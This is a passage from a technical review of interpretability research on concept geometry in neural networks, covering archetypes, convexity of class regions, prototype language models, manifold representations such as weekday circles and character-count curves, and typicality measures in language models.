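Fel and colleagues then looked for signs of archetypes in the last layer. They first compared two kinds of path between pairs of tokens. Straight lines quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to it. They took this as support for a Minkowski sum, because moving along the faces of several shapes at once would produce bent paths. But each step of a path through neighbours ends on a real activation, so these paths were bound to stay close. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is also convex, so if every token used every tile, straight lines would stay inside the space. The result fits better if different tokens use different tiles, which makes the space a union of many such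 sums, though a curved surface would also produce the result.

In the second test, archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the tokens as accurately as the SAE. Fel and colleagues found this striking because a random point in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to lie in the convex hull of a few others. But the comparison favours archetypes, because the method chooses new ones for each image while the SAE uses the same dictionary for every image. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis with nine components would always fit at least as well. Low error therefore shows that the tokens in one image vary mostly along a few dimensions, but it doesn't show that the network uses the archetypes. The test also used only one tile, so it couldn't show that several tiles add together.

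The third test measured which archetypes were active together. After sorting, the archetypes formed distinct blocks, as expected if they belonged to tiles. But separate categories can also form blocks if they tend to occur together, as fur and whiskers do. The same test on SAE entries showed no clear clusters, so the blocks may depend on the method used to describe the activations.

Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They studied one model and didn't test whether changing an archetype's weight changes what the model does. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis and don't claim that their results contradict it.

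DINOv2's training is another reason for caution. During training, one output module compares whole images with a list of 128,000 prototypes, and another compares hidden patches with a second list of the same length. Fel and colleagues point out that this favours activations that are mixtures of landmarks. Archetypes in DINOv2 might therefore reflect its training task and be missing from other networks. The link is indirect, because each module transforms the activations through several layers before comparing them, so the prototypes aren't points in the space the team analysed. Repeating the tests on an image model trained without prototypes would show how much the training task matters.

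### Many decompositions of one space

Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers can't tell from a layer's activations which tiles produced them. Suppose one tile is a line segment of length 4 from cat to rabbit, and another is a perpendicular segment of length 2 from left to right. Their sums fill a 4-by-2 rectangle. Replacing the cat–rabbit tile with two shorter tiles in the same direction, of lengths 1 and 3, would produce the same rectangle. Similarly, a regular hexagon is the sum of either two triangles or three line segments, so one researcher could report two categories with three archetypes each, and another could report three categories with two each.

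Fel and colleagues prove the general result with support functions. The support function of a region gives its furthest extent in each direction:

$$h_X(u) = \max_{x \in X}\, u \cdot x$$

When regions are added, their support functions add too. Splitting a space into tiles therefore means splitting its support function into a sum, usually in one of infinitely many possible ways. The archetypes' positions are also uncertain, because if two tiles are always in use, we can add a vector to every archetype in one and subtract it from every archetype in the other without changing any activation.

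SAEs face a similar problem when properties are either on or off, but Peng and colleagues showed that freely varying strengths can identify the correct dictionary. Archetype weights also vary, but they don't identify the correct tiles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, because these show the separate terms before the network adds them.

The hypothesis predicts that steering an activation towards an archetype will strengthen the concept until the activation reaches the archetype, and that steering further will take the activation outside its normal range. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering along SAE directions often stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths. But a network that stored concepts as directions might also fail under strong steering, because its later layers would receive activations unlike any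 in training. A better test would locate the archetype first and then check whether the effect peaks there.

### Are class regions convex?

Nearest-prototype cells are convex, so class regions that are far from convex would be evidence against prototypes of that kind. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they took two activations with the same predicted class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, ran each point through the rest of the network, and scored the share that kept the class. For graph convexity, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and scored the share of intermediate points on the path that belonged to the class. Graph convexity allows for a curved space, in which a straight line might pass through regions that the network never uses.

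The 2023 preprint covered 1,000 kinds of image, ten spoken digits, 20 newsgroup topics, eight types of blood cell and four levels of physical activity. Scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels in all five areas, and fine-tuning the networks on the classes generally raised the scores. The two measures correlated at 0.57, so they capture related but different properties.

The last layer always has perfect Euclidean convexity, because the classifier there picks the class with the highest linear score. Convexity in the earlier layers is more informative, because a deep network can combine its small convex cells into regions of almost any shape. Even there, the measurements don't show whether membership is graded, because the Euclidean score counts a point as a full member if the network gives it the right label, however close it is to the border.

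Tětková and colleagues also tested Gärdenfors's claim that convex categories are easier to learn. Classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning were recognised better afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, which account for about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Communications* and summarised it as showing that more convex regions make a model learn better, but the preprint's figures support a much weaker claim. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also reported a correlation in vision transformers between convexity and agreement with human behaviour.

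### Attention as comparison with exemplars

A network might use exemplars instead of prototypes. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) argues that, technically, exemplar and prototype models differ only in how many points represent a category.

Attention closely resembles the generalized context model, which classifies an item by its total similarity to stored examples. The squared distance between a query and a key is

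$$\|q - k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k_j$$

and rearranging gives

$$q \cdot k_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - \|q - k_j\|^2\right).$$

We can put this into the formula for attention weights. The query's length is the same for every token. If all keys have equal length, the $\|k_j\|^2$ terms are the same too, and both cancel between the top and bottom of the fraction:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\|q - k_j\|^2/2\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-\|q - k_l\|^2/2\tau}}$$

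Each weight is then the query's similarity to one key, divided by its total similarity to all keys. This matches the version of the psychological model given earlier, except that similarity falls with squared distance instead of distance. If tokens in category $A$ have the value 1 and all others have the value 0, the head's output is the model's probability that the new item belongs to $A$.

When keys differ in length, attention can give very different weights from similarity based on squared distance. With the tomato as the query, the six stored foods as keys and $\tau = 1$, similarity based on squared distance gives the fruits 78% of the weight, nearly all of it to plantain, the tomato's nearest neighbour. But the food vectors have different lengths, so attention would give carrot 73%, cabbage 27% and plantain less than 0.1%. In general, attention multiplies each similarity by $e^{\|k_j\|^2/2\tau}$,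 which gives longer keys more weight.

Even with equal lengths, the derivation describes a calculation that any attention head performs, whatever it has learned. The distances are between queries and keys, which the network computes with separate matrices, so a token's query may be far from its own key. The stored examples are also tokens in the current input, whereas a person who classifies a tomato relies on foods from past experience. The comparison is closer when a language model reads labelled examples in its prompt, because those examples are available as keys. But a key in a later layer may combine information from many tokens. *How do we generalize?* (2021) describes the same ambiguity in human memory, where the neighbour's dog could be one exemplar or a summary of every meeting with it.

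### Language models built on prototypes

Some researchers build prototypes into a network instead of looking for them afterwards. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduced PRISM, which adds a bank of learned prototypes to the end of an ordinary transformer. For each token, PRISM measures the cosine similarity between the final activation $h$ and every prototype $p_i$, sets negative results to zero and keeps only the highest. It then splits the activation into a prototype part and a remainder $r$:

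$$h = r + \sum_i a_i\, p_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the similarity to prototype $i$, or zero if PRISM didn't keep that prototype. The output matrix $W$ turns each part into scores for the next token, so a researcher can see how much each prototype contributed. In one children's story, PRISM had to predict the word after "a little" in a sentence about fixing something. A prototype for idioms supported "bit", while another supported "love" and "care".

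Because the prototype part and the remainder add up to the original activation, the split doesn't change the prediction. The prototypes affect the network through training, which penalises a large remainder, pulls each prototype towards its nearest activation and pulls each activation towards its nearest prototype. In small models trained on simple stories, Ley and colleagues found that removing the prototype part harmed predictions far more than removing the remainder.

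Language models can learn to organise their last layer around prototypes, but ordinary models don't seem to do this by themselves. Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a model they had trained normally, then fine-tuned the prototypes and output matrix. They measured how closely the prototypes matched the direction of real activations, with 1 being a perfect match. The best score was 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with prototypes from the start. Different fine-tuning might have narrowed this gap.

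The table compares PRISM with ordinary models of the same size, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks.

| Parameters and training data | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
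| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

PRISM's perplexity was 5% to 15% higher than that of ordinary models, and its accuracy was lower in four of the five comparisons. On Nemotron-CC, it had to be trained on 50 billion tokens to overtake the ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The good result for the largest FineWeb-Edu model came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer active at once, so the model's size alone may not explain it. At 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes added only 1.7% to the model's size and slowed training by only about 3%.

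PRISM's prototypes only partly fit the idea of a central point with fading membership. Cosine similarity falls as an activation turns away from a prototype, but it doesn't depend on the activation's length. Several prototypes are active at once and their contributions add together, much like those of SAE features. Ley and colleagues also steered PRISM as if its prototypes were directions. To suppress sexual content, they selected 86 of 16,384 prototypes and subtracted five times their contributions from the token scores. The average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and text quality barely changed. The experiment shows that the prototypes affect the output, but not that they function as locations in the model.

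*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes deeper in the network, replacing attention between tokens with channels built around learned prototype vectors. These channels carry information from earlier text over different time scales. Some prototypes came to stand for concepts that people can name, such as "woman", that nobody had specified in advance.

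## The case for continuous surfaces

Crisp partitions, overlapping sets and graded prototypes all require a concept to have members, even if membership is a matter of degree. But temperature is a variable, with values that can be close together or far apart rather than members. Some researchers think that many concepts in neural networks are like this, and that a network stores each one as a curve or surface in activation space, with similar values at nearby points. If they are right, assigning an activation to a category misses much of the information it contains.

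### Days on a circle

A single direction can represent temperature, because temperatures run in a line from cold to hot. It suits the days of the week less well, because Sunday comes just before Monday but would lie at the opposite end of the line. A circle can keep Sunday next to Monday, but it needs two dimensions.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for properties that need more than one dimension. They had to exclude combinations of simpler properties. For example, if latitude and longitude vary independently, a place on a map is just a combination of two properties. The breed of a dog may take up many dimensions, but only because each breed has its own yes-or-no property and no two of them occur together. They call a property irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it in either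 of these ways.

Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable groups and did not know whether such groups are rare or their method misses them.

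They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday problems right, and Llama got 143 of 144 similar problems about months. For the weekday problems, the team found a plane in which day number $a$ lies near

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{7}\right).$$

They moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

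A model can represent a concept on a circle without using the circle for arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept on a circle but did not use it for the calculation.

### Distances along a surface

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a general theory of such shapes. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of years between two dates or the angle between two hues on a colour wheel. Its first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, which changes gradually as the value does. The second is that, for values close together, the cosine similarity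 between their directions falls as the distance between the values grows.

Together, these hypotheses link distances in the concept to distances in the network. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If the cosine is about $1 - c\,d^2$ for two values a small distance $d$ apart, the vectors are

$$\sqrt{2 - 2(1 - c\,d^2)} = \sqrt{2c}\; d$$

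apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the surface is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept's values. Straight-line distances between far-apart values can still mislead, because the surface may bend through many dimensions.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on OpenAI's text embeddings for colours and dates, and on GPT-2's activations for years. After they reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, distances between dates along the curve closely matched the calendar (correlation 0.97). Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched the wheel only weakly.

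The years were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when the team measured each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. A model trained on internet text would plausibly distinguish recent years more finely. But the team adopted this scale after the obvious one had failed, and a free choice of scale could make many curves fit.

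### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model using such a curve. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and "aluminum." would need ten more, so the model should start a new line. It has to work this out from tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

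A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model stores it along a curve rather than in a single direction. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the number of characters in the line very accurately ($R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to account for 95% of their variance.

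Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is a good compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. On a single line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous activations. A curve can keep neighbours distinct while all the activations stay about the same length.

The model can also rotate a curve, which it can't usefully do with a straight line. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The cosine similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25 in the ordinary activations, but close to 1 after the head's rotation. The head therefore responds when the line of text is nearly full, whatever the line width. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and the heads together give a precise estimate of the space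 left.

Interventions support this account. Changing only the six dimensions, from the values that encoded 42 characters to the average values for another count, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions did little harm to other predictions.

Near its end, the network represents the room left for the next word and that word's length in almost perpendicular parts of activation space, so a single flat border can separate words that fit from words that don't. This final yes-or-no decision is close to a crisp partition with two cells, although the stored code is a curve.

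### Representations as sums of surfaces

A single curve can't describe a whole activation, which records many things at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation $x$ as a sum of points from a few surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a surface, $m_i$ is a point on it, $f_i$ maps that point into activation space, and $S$ is the small set of surfaces in use. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, $S$ might include one surface for temperature and another for weekdays. If a surface is a ray from the origin, its contribution is a strength multiplied by a fixed direction, so the linear representation hypothesis is a special case. The formula is also a Minkowski sum, like the one proposed for DINOv2, but with curved surfaces in place of mixtures of archetypes. Bhalla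 and colleagues offer the formula as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

An SAE can represent a surface in several ways. In one, called capture, a small fixed group of entries rebuilds every point, and their strengths act as coordinates. Ideally, the group needs only one entry for each dimension the surface spans, so a flat circle needs two. In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch of the surface, as if the SAE had a separate entry for each day. In dilution, which lies between the two, many entries cover overlapping stretches, several are active at each point, and no small group can rebuild the whole surface.

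Bhalla and colleagues proved that a dictionary can capture a surface if a group of its entries spans the surface's dimensions, its entries are not too similar to one another, and the reconstruction error is low. But the proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active entries, which a trained encoder may not match.

To see what training produces, they built artificial data from 48 known surfaces in 128 dimensions, using six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 entries, allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once, and scored them on points that each combined four surfaces. Small groups of entries rebuilt the surfaces best when the limit was about four active entries. Raising the limit further increased the number of redundant entries active at each point. A limit of four is surprisingly low,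 because fully capturing four average surfaces at once would take about ten entries. Limits of 8 to 16 worked best on another measure, which scored how clearly the entries formed groups.

### Surfaces in Llama

The team then examined layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They varied one quantity at a time, using prompts such as "They are 40 years old", and plotted the activations. Temperature and age formed lines, days formed a circle, and years formed a helix. Colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Other datasets covered geography, formality, sentence length and political bias.

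They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs captured the surfaces compactly. Accuracy kept improving as the team added entries, until there were many more entries than the surface had dimensions. Each entry covered part of a surface. On the surface for years, some entries responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Much of the team works at Goodfire, and the company's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes two entries at opposite ends of the temperature surface, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat.

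Two SAEs could have quite different entries and still arrange the points of a surface in much the same way. This may help explain why SAEs trained on the same model don't always learn the same entries. It also means that someone who reads entries one by one may mistake fragments of a variable for separate concepts.

### Finding surfaces from entries that fire together

If an SAE has split a surface among many entries, researchers need a way to regroup them. Counting how often two entries are active together isn't enough, because unrelated topics can also occur together, and some entries are active on almost everything. Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, which separates direct links between entries from these other effects. Let $s_i$ be 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

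$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often an entry is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two entries tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured surfaces should produce positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two entries belong to the same surface.

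On nine entries from three known surfaces (colours, days and temperature), the couplings and the simpler measure of how likely one entry is to be active when another is both separated the groups clearly. The similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find their circles, did not.

Without any labels, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias as separate groups in one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a surface nobody had looked for, which tracked how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific text described. The political texts were synthetic, so it isn't clear how well the political bias surface describes bias in ordinary writing. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the method is a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the groups.

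To test whether Llama uses the surfaces, the researchers divided each one into 5 to 10 ranges, found the centroid of each range and moved activations in small steps from one centroid to the next. The probabilities of related words changed smoothly. For temperature, these words ranged from "freezing" through "nice" to "burning". The tests covered temperature, age, years, colours and days, but not political bias or scientific uncertainty, the two surfaces closest to a learned value. There is therefore no evidence yet that Llama's output depends on those two.

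### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Seven SAE entries for seven days could be fragments of a continuous circle or seven categories that happen to lie in a ring. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

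Gupta and colleagues tested the same idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little evidence of a continuum between the days. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly. Smooth changes after late steering are therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19 of 32, which may partly explain their result for weekdays.

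The team then looked for anything that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the ring, along the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.
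- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations inwards, towards the centre of the ring, and left them lined up with one of the two days.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations at first seemed to spread into the gaps. Most of this came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once the team subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

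This is good evidence against a continuous weekday ring, but weekdays are an easy case for the sceptic because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues did not test colour or any other concept with continuous values. They also acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand what it means when a region of activation space is insensitive to small changes.

### Blocks as units

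Instead of regrouping an SAE's entries afterwards, researchers can look for groups from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their methods block-sparse featurizers, a featurizer being any method that splits activations into parts. Each unit is a block $D_g$ of several directions, and the activation is a sum over the few blocks in use:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

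The list $z_g$ gives the position inside block $g$. In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps the blocks whose lists have the greatest length, $\|z_g\|$, and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of blocks but lets the position inside each block vary freely. The numbers in $z_g$ can be negative, while an SAE's activities can't. Two SAE entries can therefore reach only the wedge between their directions, and a circle around the origin requires more than two entries.

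On artificial sums of known surfaces, single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each surface's contribution, close to the 99% possible, while an SAE recovered about 53%. Mixtures of factor analyzers in their published form also did poorly, as one might expect, since they assign each activation to a single region. Because the data followed the assumptions behind the blocks, these results show only that the method works if networks store sums of surfaces, not whether networks do so.

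The results from real image models are therefore more informative. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks described the activations more compactly than SAEs. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that most of the 32,000 blocks effectively used two to four dimensions, even when 16 were available. One block followed the parts of an arch from its base to its top. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving within another block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

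Blocks also helped explain an old finding about InceptionV1, which has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. A single block contained the full range of angles. It also contained a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve upside down.

A three-dimensional block could represent three separate properties that usually occur together, rather than a curved surface. The average number of dimensions can't distinguish these cases. The test Engels and colleagues used, which checks whether a rotation splits the block into independent parts, would help.

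### Which concepts suit a surface

Colour, time, temperature, age and counts suit this view best because their values have a natural order or distance, and values in between make sense. Proper names are less suitable. Modell and colleagues mention the Eiffel Tower as an example of a feature that is simply present or absent, and nothing sensible lies halfway between the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben. Grammatical categories such as singular and plural usually have a few separate values too. Some of these concepts may still have continuous attributes, such as a landmark's location and age.

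The theory can accommodate such cases because Modell and colleagues allow a feature to have only one value, or a few separate ones. A name is then a "surface" with a single point. But if every concept counts as a surface, calling concepts surfaces explains nothing. To make a testable prediction, the view must include the claim that intermediate points on a surface represent intermediate values, and that the network treats them that way.

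### Categories and prototypes on a surface

A continuous surface can still contain categories. On a ring of hues, "orange" could be a stretch between red and yellow, and the best example of orange could be a point within that stretch. Later layers could treat such stretches as a partition, as overlapping sets or as graded categories.

But the favoured point would usually not be the centroid. If warm colours cover half of an evenly filled ring, their centroid lies 36% of the way from the ring to its centre, where there are no ordinary colours. A straight line between two warm colours also leaves the ring, so a stretch of a ring can fail Tětková and colleagues' test of Euclidean convexity but pass their test of graph convexity.

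Claude represents character counts along a curve that several of these accounts can describe at once. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both, just as an item can belong to two overlapping sets. Each feature is most active near the middle of its stretch and fades on both sides, as category membership does with distance from a prototype.

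Weekdays fit prototypes less well. The seven days are favoured angles on the ring, in the sense that the output is least sensitive to small changes there. But these stable regions extend beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel, and activations move further out along a spoke as a sentence becomes more definite about the day. In that respect, each day is more like a direction than a central point.

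## Do networks store typicality or only category membership?

A network can treat apples and plantains as equally good fruits if it stores fruit as a crisp cell or a yes-or-no set, but not if it stores fruit as a graded prototype, because the two then lie at different distances from the centre. Researchers have therefore looked for typicality inside language and image models, usually by comparing embeddings with ratings psychologists collected in the 1970s. Their results disagree, partly because they measured typicality in different ways.

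### Categories without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran the broadest comparison. They digitised two of Rosch's datasets and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 language models. Some were encoder models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word. Most were decoder models such as Llama, which use only the text before it. The team used both static embeddings, which a model looks up for each token before any processing, and contextual embeddings, which are activations from later layers as the model processes a sentence like "This is a robin."

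To find out whether the models group items as people do, the team used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around centroids. They then compared the clusters $U$ with the human categories $V$ using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - E}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big) - E}$$

Here $I(U;V)$ is the information an item's cluster provides about its human category, $E$ is the average of this quantity for random clusters of the same sizes, and $H$ is the information in each grouping by itself. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

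Every model beat chance. The average AMI was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, and BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. For static embeddings, the paper's text gives an average of about 0.45, but its detailed table has no score above 0.29 and puts many Llama and Qwen models near zero. K-means, like a mixture model, finds clusters even in a smooth cloud of points, so a high AMI isn't evidence of crisp borders.

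For typicality, the team measured the cosine similarity between each item and its category, and compared the resulting order with people's ratings using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. Most models scored below 0.2. The table gives some of the correlations for static embeddings and for the layer with the best AMI.

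| Model | Static: Rosch 1973 | Static: Rosch 1975 | Static: McCloskey | Best layer: Rosch 1973 | Best layer: Rosch 1975 | Best layer: McCloskey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CLIP text encoder (B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
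| Phi 2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Word2vec, a much older method with one fixed embedding per word, scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

### The compression explanation

Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress categories aggressively while people keep more detail. Their evidence is a score for any grouping $C$ of a set of items $X$:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar e_c\|^2$$

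The first term is the information, in bits, that an item's cluster gives about the item's identity. It is zero when all items share one cluster and highest when each item has its own. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and its cluster's centroid $\bar e_c$. The team set the weight $\beta$ to 1. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

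The six foods from earlier show why this comparison is unfair. Grouping them as three fruits and three vegetables takes 1 bit and gives a distortion of 5, so $\mathcal{L} = 6$. Moving plantain, at (5, 5), to the vegetable group reduces the bits to 0.92, the distortion to 2.75 and $\mathcal{L}$ to 3.67. K-means chooses clusters to reduce this same distortion, so its clusters tend to score lower than categories that people formed for other reasons. A lower score for the clusters is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has discarded detail. The score also had no significant correlation, across 13 models, with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

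### Name, centroid or axis

The paper describes its typicality measure in two ways. The main text compares an item with its category's name, such as "robin" with "bird", while the captions of the results tables say that the comparison is with the category's centroid. (The captions also say that higher human scores mean less typical, so the team presumably reversed the scale before treating positive correlations as agreement.)

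*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) offers a third measure of typicality. In this theory, a trained network has an axis for each distinction between categories, and an item's typicality is its position along that axis.

Suppose people rank apple as the best example of a fruit, then mango, then plantain. Suppose also that the word "fruit" lies at (6, 4), closer to the vegetables than the average fruit does, because people often write about fruit and vegetables together.

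- Cosine similarity to the fruit centroid, at (8, 2), gives apple, mango, plantain. The correlation with people is 1.
- Position along the axis from the vegetable centroid to the fruit centroid gives mango, apple, plantain, and a correlation of 0.5.
- Cosine similarity to the word "fruit" gives plantain, apple, mango, and a correlation of −0.5.

The activations are the same each time, so a low correlation with the category's name may reflect where the name lies. The axis measure has no peak at the centre, so a network that scored well on it would fit Barsalou's ideals better than it would fit a central prototype.

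### Why old embeddings beat new models

Word2vec is unlikely to contain more information about which birds are typical than a model with 70 billion parameters. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) reviews reasons why contextual embeddings are poor measuring instruments even when they contain more information. They mix meaning with syntax, word frequency, punctuation and the way a word splits into tokens, in proportions that vary by layer. Activations also tend to cluster around a few shared directions, which can make cosine similarity a poor guide to meaning. Word2vec's embeddings blend a word's senses but leave out much of this clutter.

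A decoder's static embeddings are only the input to its later layers. Llama's tokeniser also splits the items into 2.2 tokens on average, and Shani and colleagues averaged the embeddings of those tokens. This splitting can't fully explain the low scores, because Gemma splits the items into only 1.65 tokens, the same as BERT, and still scored low. Shani and colleagues found no relation between tokenisation and their results.

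Choosing the layer with the best AMI may also make typicality harder to detect. A layer separates categories well if it pulls the members of each one close together, which leaves less variation within the category to compare with people's ratings. In neural collapse, the extreme case, no such variation is left. Phi 2 is an exception to the pattern.

Decoder models represent fine-grained similarity somewhere in their activations. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between activations and people's judgements of how similar things are in kind. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, given a neutral prompt. Typicality is different from similarity between two items, but a model that represents similarity this well has most of the information required to compute typicality.

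### Prototype and exemplar rules on the same activations

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used descriptions instead of single words to elicit concepts. They gave Llama 3 70B a few descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description followed by an arrow. For example, after "Earth's natural satellite →", the model should produce "moon". They took the activation at the arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept.

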